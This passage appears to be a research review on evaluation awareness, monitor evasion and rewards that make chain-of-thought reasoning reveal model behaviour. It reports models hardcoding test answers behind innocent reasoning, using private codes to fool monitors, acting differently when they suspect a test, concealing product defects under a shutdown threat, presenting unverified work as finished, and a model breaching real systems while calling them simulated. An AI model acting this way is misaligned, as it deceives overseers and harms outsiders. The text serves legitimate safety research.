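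Souly and colleagues think that task-driven awareness may be unavoidable. They also point out that this awareness doesn't spoil a test if deployment contains the same tasks, because the same suspicion would arise there. This is a good reason to hold the task fixed in the penalty. An agent that behaves well whenever it sees an opportunity for sabotage will also behave well when the opportunity is real, whatever it suspects. The argument fails if the agent can tell staged opportunities from real ones, and nobody can check whether it can without records of real ones.

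Task cues seem to matter a lot in other tests too. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and found that their awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing system prompt instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking, an easy change where it applies, eliminated the awareness even in capable models.

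Larger models also seem to rely on cues that are harder to remove. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models whether prompts came from a test and sorted the reasons the models gave. For models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details, such as multiple-choice options. For models approaching 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons concerned remembered benchmarks or the apparent purpose of the question.

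Singh and Chaudhary then took 200 prompts that models confidently classified as tests and tried to change the classification. Rewording the prompts worked for 48% of them. Steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs, worked for 27%. The two together worked for 71%, so models still recognised more than a quarter of the prompts as tests. A developer can treat multiple-choice formatting as part of C, but rewriting a question to hide its purpose may turn it into a different task.

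### Recognition without words

Many developers measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its reasoning for remarks about tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared such remarks with activations in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a linear probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was "talking to a real user" or to an AI evaluator, then used it to separate real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the probe ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random conversation more than 70% of the time in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark gave no sign of awareness.

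Across prompts, the probe's score and the remarks had less than 0.04 nats of mutual information, about the same as random directions in the activations gave. This is partly because the remarks were so rare that their scores had at most 0.24 nats of entropy, which left little for any probe to predict. The probe may also have detected differences in subject or style between the two datasets. Still, in three of the four models tried, steering towards the "evaluator" side made the model mention tests more often, so the direction has some connection with the idea of being tested. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the probe already worked before any fine-tuning. A regime penalty would therefore have to work against something the models learned from ordinary text.

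That makes a penalty more likely to hide the cue without removing it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives an example that involved no penalty. Models that could pick out tests in chat transcripts mostly failed once the researchers changed the format, but a probe trained on the original format still separated test prompts from non-test prompts almost perfectly. An overseer who looked only at the models' answers would have concluded that the information was gone.

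A drop in how often models mention being tested can be just as misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

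Donnelly and colleagues built a model to study this silence. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that print a section sign in their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained the model not to mention tests or the sign in its reasoning, and used the sign as a label for each answer. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 14.8% of answers to ordinary conversations. When the researchers used a system prompt stating that the model was not in a test, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset.

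They then tried to predict the sign from activations earlier in the response, using three kinds of tool built on the original model. The best linear probe had a median score of 0.66 over four datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best tool overall, which translates activations into likely words, reached 0.72. All three kinds were close to chance on one of the datasets. The tools failed even though this was a fairly easy case, in which the model responded mostly to exam-like questions and hardly at all to signs of a safety test.

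A model can keep behaving differently in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65.3 points more often. By the earlier bound, if tests and deployment are equally common, a gap of 65.3 points requires at least 0.21 nats of information about which of the two the model is in. A penalty on remarks about testing would not have penalized the use of that information.

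### Making one behaviour out of two

If the penalty works, the agent behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. That shared behaviour could be the good behaviour it used to show in tests or the bad behaviour it kept for deployment. The penalty is zero in both cases, so the reward determines which one the agent learns.

Steering experiments give some idea of how a model might behave if it couldn't tell it was being tested. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, also used a model trained to write more type hints in tests, and steered it until it behaved in tests as it would in deployment. The steering direction came from the model before that training, so an overseer wouldn't need to know what the training had taught. This kind of steering leaves the deployed model unchanged and aims only to make behavior in tests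 a better guide to behavior in deployment.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. Some of its good conduct in tests apparently depended on recognizing them, and a version that couldn't do so might have behaved worse in tests without behaving any better in deployment. By contrast, in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering a model with 8 billion parameters towards "deployment" made it slightly safer, lowering the success rate of harmful requests by about 7.5 percentage points.

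Making a model blind to test cues is useful even when it reveals worse behaviour, because the developer learns about that behaviour before release. But this improves safety only if someone acts on the finding.

### Attacks on real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. The prompts told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models saw evidence that the systems were real, and in the two clearest cases they mostly explained it away.

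Claude Mythos 5 did the most serious damage. To reach its target, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the outputs the model had received, one by one, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated its evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

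Researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

A regime penalty would have been near zero here, because the action carried almost no information about the realism cue, even though the behaviour common to both regimes was an attack on outsiders. The case also shows what goes wrong when the same action has a different loss in each regime. The assignment was to break into a simulated company, but breaking into a real one was harmful.

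The outcome changed only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the server was a live host on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, depended on such statements even more. In the original run, it recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when the statement described a simulation. If the two statements were equally common, the model's behaviour would carry a full bit of information about the regime. A penalty on using that information would therefore be largest for the one dependence that reliably ended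 the attack.

Claude Opus 4.7's behavior shows a better way to divide the prompt. The model identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. When the researchers inserted a registration record showing an established business, the share of samples in which the model accessed the site fell only from 69% to 67%. A banner saying access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, most of it harmless reading, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

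So a developer might treat authorisation as part of the task and realism as the cue. An agent that attacks only the machines its instructions name behaves acceptably whether or not they are real, and tests of such an agent would be informative. When Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so we can't tell from the test what they would do if they were wrong about that.

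A use penalty can't produce the better agent by itself, because discouraging the use of realism doesn't make an agent heed its authorisation. None of the original prompts stated which systems were in scope. When the researchers added a reminder of the scope to Mythos 5's run, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

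Rewarding the right behaviour seems to do more. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same checkpoint on a wider range of exercises, including impossible ones that rewarded the model for accepting failure. A grader scored how far each model distorted the evidence to justify continuing, from 1 (not at all) to 10. The released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8.

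## Rewarding reasoning that reveals what the model will do

Strouse and colleagues could turn their penalty for revealing a goal into a bonus by changing the sign of λ, and a developer can do the same with a model's chain of thought. A monitor reads the reasoning in order to predict what the model will do. If a coding agent describes a general method and then hardcodes the answers to the tests, the monitor makes the wrong prediction. A developer can discourage this by rewarding

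I(O;Z|X)

which is the information that the reasoning Z gives about the output O beyond what the prompt X already gives. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out when this helps a monitor, and trained models with it. (Anwar studied the steganographic gap with a different group.)

### What a monitor gains from reading

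Let Y be a property of the output that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program hardcodes its answers. Compare two ideal monitors that both know exactly how the model tends to behave. One sees only the prompt, and the other also sees the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues prove that the second monitor's accuracy exceeds the first's by an amount δ that satisfies

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X))

with the information in nats. The proof is short:

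1. An ideal monitor names the most probable value of Y, so its accuracy is the probability of that value.
2. Reading the reasoning changes the probabilities of Y. The highest probability can't rise by more than the distance between the old distribution and the new one.
3. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance in terms of the KL divergence between the two, and the average of this divergence is I(Y;Z|X).

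In step 2, the paper measures distance as the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. The argument only needs the total variation distance, so the bound can be halved. Suppose half of all outputs are hardcoded, and a monitor that reads the reasoning is right 90% of the time. The monitor gains 0.40 in accuracy from 0.37 nats of information. The paper's bound on this gain is 0.86, and the halved bound is 0.43.

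For a monitor to be right about a balanced yes-or-no property 70% of the time, the reasoning has to supply at least 0.12 bits of information about it. The minimum rises to 0.53 bits for 90% accuracy and 0.92 bits for 99%.

A developer can't list every property that a monitor might one day need, so the reward covers the whole output. Because Y depends only on the output and the prompt,

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

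If the left side is zero, the reasoning can't help with any property. But the left side can be large while the first term on the right is zero. For example, reasoning that settles only the names of a program's variables carries a lot of information about the output but none about whether the program is hardcoded. I(O;Z|X) > 0 is therefore necessary for successful monitoring but not sufficient. Similarly, when a model can't do a task without reasoning, the reasoning must carry information about the output, but it need not be the information the monitor needs.

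Another problem is that the objective assumes monitors already know the model's habits. Suppose a model hardcodes its answers in every attempt at some problem. Y never varies, so I(Y;Z|X) is zero, and an ideal monitor learns nothing from a confession. The objective therefore doesn't reward the model for confessing, even though a real monitor that doesn't know the habit would learn a great deal. For the same reason, a use penalty can't penalize the use of a fact that never varies.

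### Where a real monitor falls short

*Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* gives two requirements for monitoring: the reasoning has to contain enough information about the property, and the monitor has to be able to extract it. Anwar and colleagues divide failures of the second kind into two parts:

shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2·(information gap + elicitation error))

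The information gap is the average KL divergence between the outputs the model would produce after its reasoning and the outputs the monitor expects. It is large if the model reasons in a private code. The elicitation error is the average divergence between the true verdict on a given output and the monitor's verdict. It is large if the monitor would accept a plausible excuse for hardcoded answers even when it can see the program.

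A monitor that uses the model itself to predict the output has no information gap, since it makes exactly the predictions that the model's own probabilities imply. This could help against private codes, but it does not reduce the elicitation error. The researchers expect the elicitation error to matter more for current models, because these models are poor at steganography.

An ideal monitor of outputs is always at least as good as an ideal monitor of reasoning, because the prompt and output together determine Y. A real monitor may still do better with the reasoning, because "I'll return the expected values" is easier to interpret than 200 lines of code that do so, and therefore contains more usable information.

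### Scoring sixteen attempts

To turn I(O;Z|X) into a reward, the training program needs to know how probable each output would have been after different reasoning. It gets this from the group of attempts that its training algorithm already makes at each prompt:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at one prompt, each with its own reasoning z and output o.
2. For each output, the program computes the probability that the model would give it after each of the 16 pieces of reasoning.
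3. The score of attempt i is

log π(oᵢ|zᵢ,x) − log [(1/16)·Σ_k π(oᵢ|z_k,x)]

4. The program divides the score by the length of the output, multiplies it by a constant a, caps it at b and adds it to the other rewards.

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15 pieces of reasoning. The average over all 16 is 0.15, so the score before scaling is ln(0.9/0.15) = ln 6, or 1.79 nats. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after all 16, the score is zero, because the reasoning made no difference. To score well, a model has to produce varied outputs, each much more likely after its own reasoning than after the others.

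Before the scaling, this is a contrastive estimate of mutual information that can't exceed ln 16. Like any lower bound, it is safe to maximise, but its absolute size is less reliable. In one experiment below, the average after dividing by length was −0.116 nats, although mutual information can't be negative.

### Three tasks with a loophole

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on tasks where the model could earn the task reward without doing the work. An output counts as a hack if it earns the task reward but fails a stricter check.

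In the coding task, the model saw a short Python problem and two of its three tests. It earned the task reward by passing those two, so it could succeed by hardcoding their answers. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on code that did this, so that it would try the same approach. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number, and the prompt hinted at this. In the third task, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The task reward required only that the translation compile, and a statement consisting only of "True" does. A separate language model judged whether each translation meant the same as the original.

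The trained models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The monitor, another copy of Qwen2.5, read the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. In some runs the model also earned a monitor reward whenever the monitor found nothing suspicious, which gave it a reason to deceive the monitor. The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps.

| Task | Rewards | Hacks | Monitor accuracy | Correct outputs |
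|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 96% | 92% | 3% |
| Coding | Task and monitor | 72% | 28% | 25% |
| Coding | Task, monitor and information | 12% | 89% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Task only | 99% | 32% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 97% | 6% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor and information | 1% | 94% | 19% |
| Lean | Task only | 85% | 16% | 14% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98% | 1% | 1% |
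| Lean | Task, monitor and information | 26% | 51% | 23% |

The monitor reward by itself taught the models to write innocent reasoning and hack anyway. In one coding example, the model wrote that it would go through a tuple and leave out any nested tuples, but its program checked for the two test inputs and returned the expected answers. The information reward makes this harder to sustain because the output has to follow from the reasoning. With all three rewards, a model scores best by writing innocent reasoning and then the code that reasoning describes. The information reward alone doesn't favour honest code, since a model that openly announces a hack and then writes it can score just as well.

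The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the monitor can detect hacks. With hacks at 12%, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 88% of the time, almost the same as the real monitor's 89%. It would be more accurate than the real monitor on mathematics (99% to 94%) and on Lean (74% to 51%). The experiments show clearly that hacking fell, but not that the monitor could catch the hacks that remained.

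Scores for the reasoning itself are better evidence that it became more informative. GPT-5.4-mini rated the reasoning's coverage from 0 to 4, based on how completely it contained the steps needed to reach the output. On coding, coverage was 0.81 with the task reward alone, 1.67 with the monitor reward added and 2.60 with all three. Going from the task reward alone to all three raised coverage from 0.98 to 2.47 on Lean and from 2.13 to 3.33 on mathematics. But on mathematics, adding only the monitor reward raised it to 3.27, even though 97% of those outputs were hacks. A judge can therefore rate reasoning as complete even when it doesn't lead to the model's answer.

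Rewarding the model whenever the monitor's verdict is correct reduced hacking more than the information reward did, to 5% on coding, 1% on mathematics and 6% on Lean. But this alternative requires a correct label for every output. The information reward needs no labels, which matters most for tasks like the Lean one, where no easy and reliable check exists.

### Obfuscation that nobody rewarded

On mathematics and Lean, monitor accuracy collapsed even when training gave the model no reward for deceiving the monitor. The mathematics model wrote working that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave a negative answer. Perhaps it didn't need to reason about which answer to give, since the prompt already specified that negative answers would be rewarded. On coding, the model trained on the task reward alone still wrote openly about what it was doing. In one example, it wrote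 that it had only two cases to handle, "so we can hardcode the results".

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training that judges only outputs can still obfuscate a model's reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to produce safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces that reasoning too.

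This doesn't happen in all training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor, although training on overly hard tasks brought negligible gains. The mathematics task above used only problems that an older model, Llama 3 8B, had solved in less than 10% of its attempts.

### Why Lean was harder

About a quarter of the Lean translations were still hacks after training with all three rewards. On coding with monitor pressure, the information estimate and monitor accuracy had fallen closely together, with a rank correlation of 0.93. On Lean the two were only weakly related under every combination of rewards, which Anwar and colleagues think explains the smaller effect. They repeated the Lean experiment with Google's Gemma 4 12B and got similar results. By the end of training with the task reward alone, 83% of outputs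 were hacks and the monitor was right 17% of the time. With all three rewards, 18% were hacks and the monitor was right 51% of the time.

Models trained with the information reward also performed somewhat worse than models trained directly on the stricter checks. They gave correct outputs 71% of the time rather than 78% on coding, 19% rather than 24% on mathematics, and 23% rather than 34% on Lean. The multiplier a and the cap b need tuning for each model. On coding, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept hacking when the cap was too low. When the cap was too high, the model often wrote almost no reasoning and no working code, because such outputs scored well on information.

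### Copying the answer into the reasoning

The most reliable way for a model to make its output predictable is to write that output in its reasoning first. On Lean, 53% of the reasoning texts from models trained with the information reward contained the complete final translation word for word, compared with none from models trained on the stricter check.

The researchers reply that the model was drafting. It typically finished the copied passage about three quarters of the way through its reasoning, and sometimes corrected the draft afterwards. When the researchers deleted all copied passages, monitor accuracy on Lean hardly changed, moving from 51.2% to 51.6%, and on coding and mathematics it fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. So copying doesn't explain the accuracy figures, though the Lean figure wasn't high to begin with. A copied output would still be some use to an overseer, who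 could see the action before the model took it, but it wouldn't explain why the model chose that action.

A cleverer model might copy on purpose. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on graduate-level science questions and told it about the reward. In one prompt, they said that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. In another, they described the reward formula and how to exploit it.

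| What the prompt disclosed | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | Information estimate | Judged deliberate gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 0.051 | 0.1% |
| Predictable answers earn reward | 55% | 0.064 | 0.9% |
| The formula and how to exploit it | 26% | 0.058 | 1.1% |

The researchers conclude that current models could game the reward but mostly don't, which seems somewhat generous. The judge, another language model, rarely flagged deliberate gaming, but copying became far more common, and the estimate rose by about a quarter with the first of the two disclosures.

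On questions like these, copying the answer gets no reward if all 16 attempts reach the same one, because that answer is about equally predictable after any of them. Copying is rewarded when the attempts differ, as 16 Lean translations of one theorem usually do, if only in their wording.

### Private codes

The score uses the model's own probabilities, so it counts information that only the model can decode. Suppose a model describes a general method whenever it is about to hardcode, and hardcoding whenever it is about to write a general solution. Its descriptions reveal a full bit about its output, but a monitor that takes them literally is wrong every time.

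Anwar and colleagues built a task in which a private code was the best strategy. The model had to solve simple equations, such as 32u + 4 = 3044, while convincing the monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the information reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model deceived the monitor almost every time by leaving out steps, and still solved nearly 60% of the equations. Five runs with the information reward had differing results. In one, the model stopped deceiving the monitor and solved almost everything openly. In three, it left out fewer steps and wrote some mistakes that it ignored in its answer. In the last, the model's reasoning was unintelligible to the monitor and earned by far the highest information estimate, but the model could no longer solve the equations.

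The information reward therefore discourages the model from leaving things out but does not discourage it from using a code. The small model failed to develop a successful code here because it lacked the skill, and Karpov's results suggest that this skill grows with general ability. A larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still got the monitor to reject 80% of its correct solutions even with the information reward. When the researchers warned the monitor about missing steps, the reward restored the monitor's accuracy almost completely.

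One possible fix is to compute the score with the monitor's probabilities instead of the model's, since encoded reasoning would then score low. The researchers mention this but didn't try it, because they expect it to make estimation and training harder.

### A training stage for monitorability

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) uses a different defence against codes. It applies the information reward in a separate stage of training, with no task reward or labels. This stage also has no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The objective differs from the earlier one in two ways.

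The first change focuses training on the least informative traces, where a trace is the reasoning text from one attempt. The average score can rise when clear traces become clearer, even if the opaque ones, which worry an overseer most, don't improve. The program therefore caps each score at the 75th percentile for its prompt, so the top quarter of traces all get the same reward and the model gains only by improving the rest. In tests with GPT-OSS-120B, capping the scores gave better reasoning than rewarding the plain average in every comparison, both on average and for the worst of four traces per question.

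The second is a limit on how far training can change what follows a given trace:

χ²(π(·|X,Z) ‖ π_ref(·|X,Z)) ≤ ε

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, and the divergence between two distributions P and Q is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(o) − Q(o))²/Q(o)

Dividing by Q(o) makes the divergence very large when a rare output becomes common. Suppose that in the starting model, a trace describing a general method leads to hardcoded answers 1% of the time. If training raised this to 50%, so that the description became a sign of hardcoding, the divergence would be 24, while the KL divergence would be only 1.6 nats. With a budget of 0.4, the share could rise to about 7%.

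A limit on the overall mix of outputs wouldn't prevent codes, because the model could swap the meanings of two traces and still produce each output as often as before. The limit on what follows each trace penalizes new meanings, while leaving the model free to choose which traces it writes. However, it doesn't protect against a code that the starting model already uses, and if anything helps preserve that code.

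### Undoing two kinds of concealment

To test recovery on coding, the researchers took a model that had learned to deceive the monitor in the earlier Python task and trained it with the new objective. They avoided the problem with overall accuracy by measuring the monitor's recall (the share of hacks it flags) and its false alarms separately.

| Model | Hacks | Correct outputs | Recall on hacks | False alarms |
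|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward and χ² limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, the monitor still missed almost two thirds of the hacks, but there were far fewer hacks. Undetected hacks fell from about 85 of every 100 programs before recovery to about 17 afterwards. Without the limit, there were only about 5, but more than two thirds of the programs failed even the visible tests, and the monitor flagged a fifth of the outputs that weren't hacks. The results without the limit also varied widely between runs.

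The customer-support model had learned concealment from documents alone, through a method from Haskins, Chughtai and Engels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects at NovaTech, a fictional company. They then trained it on documents about a monitor that reads the reasoning and the threat of shutdown if the monitor finds signs of concealment. None of the documents contained an example of obfuscated reasoning. Even so, when customers asked about a defect recorded in the company's internal data, the model denied it 55.6% of the time. It typically reasoned that no public advisory existed, so the answer was "no". A monitor that saw the reasoning but not the answer caught 39.5% of the denials.

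After 700 steps of training with the new objective, the model denied 24.5% of the defects, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. False alarms fell from 9.4% to 0.8%. In scenarios where the model lied at least once both before and after training, recall rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, which suggests that the improvement did not come only from the model lying about different defects.

The drop in denials is less certain than the rise in recall. Denials averaged 14.1% at step 500 before rising again, and the final figure has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The recovery was incomplete, since GPT-OSS-120B had denied only 0.7% of defects before it learned to conceal them. The denials disappeared altogether without the χ² limit, which keeps the model close to its starting point, in this case a model that lied.

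### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

A model that hacks while its reasoning looks innocent can make that reasoning more informative in two ways. It can keep hacking but describe the hack in its reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. Or it can switch to reasoning and behaviour that already match, such as describing a general method and then implementing it, which they call replacement.

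They tested on coding whether recovery had replaced the reasoning or changed its meaning, by separating the reasoning from the code. The model from before recovery wrote correct programs 12.0% of the time when given its own traces and 47.6% of the time when given the recovered model's traces. The recovered model did only slightly better with those same traces (48.2%). The improvement therefore came almost entirely from writing different reasoning, and a given trace still led to correct code about as often as before. This is some evidence that the χ² limit kept meanings from changing, although training without the limit gave no clear sign of changed meanings either.

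The objective rewards both routes equally. Anwar and colleagues suggest that honest solutions replaced hacks on coding tasks because the model could still find honest solutions, while openly described hacks had become rare under pressure from the monitor. A developer can't count on the same outcome elsewhere. If a model can't solve a problem honestly, the training may only lead it to announce the hack, which would still help a monitor but wouldn't improve the model's behaviour.

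### Longer reasoning

More informative reasoning tends to be longer, and longer reasoning takes more compute to produce and gives a judge more to credit. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so part of the gain from rewarding informative reasoning might come from length alone.

Anwar and colleagues tested the trade-off by first training GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly. On difficult science questions, the typical trace shrank from 881 tokens (words or parts of words) to 261. Its monitorability score, which combines coverage with legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new objective then raised the score to 3.66 with traces of 384 tokens. This recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. The result was weaker on competition mathematics, where the objective recovered 24% of the lost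 score and kept 73% of the reduction in length.

The same training made traces 44% longer in the model that had never learned to be brief, and it raised the score by only 0.05.

The researchers also looked for stretches of reasoning that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the model that hadn't learned brevity, the share of traces with at least one such stretch rose from 42% to 45%, well within the margin of error, while the average trace grew from 71 sentences to 115. On moral dilemmas with a hint that pushed a smaller model towards one answer, the share rose from 24% to 32%. But the traces more than doubled in length and these stretches became sparser, so most of the added text seems to have had little effect on the answer.

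However, longer reasoning is not reliably more open. In the first paper's coding experiments, the models that wrote the most were the ones deceiving the monitor. Shorter reasoning also doesn't have to hide much. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three ways of training models to reason briefly. In most settings, the reasoning became a less faithful guide to the models' decisions on related inputs, mainly because the models became less consistent. But the models still acknowledged what had influenced their answers, even when their reasoning was much shorter.

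### Beyond planted failures

All the recovery tests began with models that the researchers had deliberately damaged. To see whether the method helps an ordinary model, Anwar and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with three sets of harmful requests. Two monitors read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether its response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. Unsafe responses became less common on two of the sets and stayed about as common on the third.

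Mismatches also arise on their own in stronger models. The paper cites OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given coding tasks it couldn't complete because the necessary tools were missing. The model recognised the problem in its reasoning and often considered explaining it, but its final reply could still present unverified work as finished. Nobody has yet shown that the new training would correct this kind of failure, and the paper lists this among its open questions.

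No other group seems to have reproduced the results, either. The two papers share most of their authors, who ran the repeat experiments on other models themselves. The closest outside work is *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which restructures training instead of adding a reward, so that information relevant to the answer has to pass through the reasoning. It reports that shortcuts became more visible in the reasoning, and its methods could in principle be combined with an information reward.

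The theory covers only properties of the output. An overseer may also want to know what a model believes or intends, including whether it thinks it is being tested. If a model suspects a test but would give the same answer anyway, mentioning the suspicion doesn't make the output more predictable, so the reward gives the model no reason to mention it.
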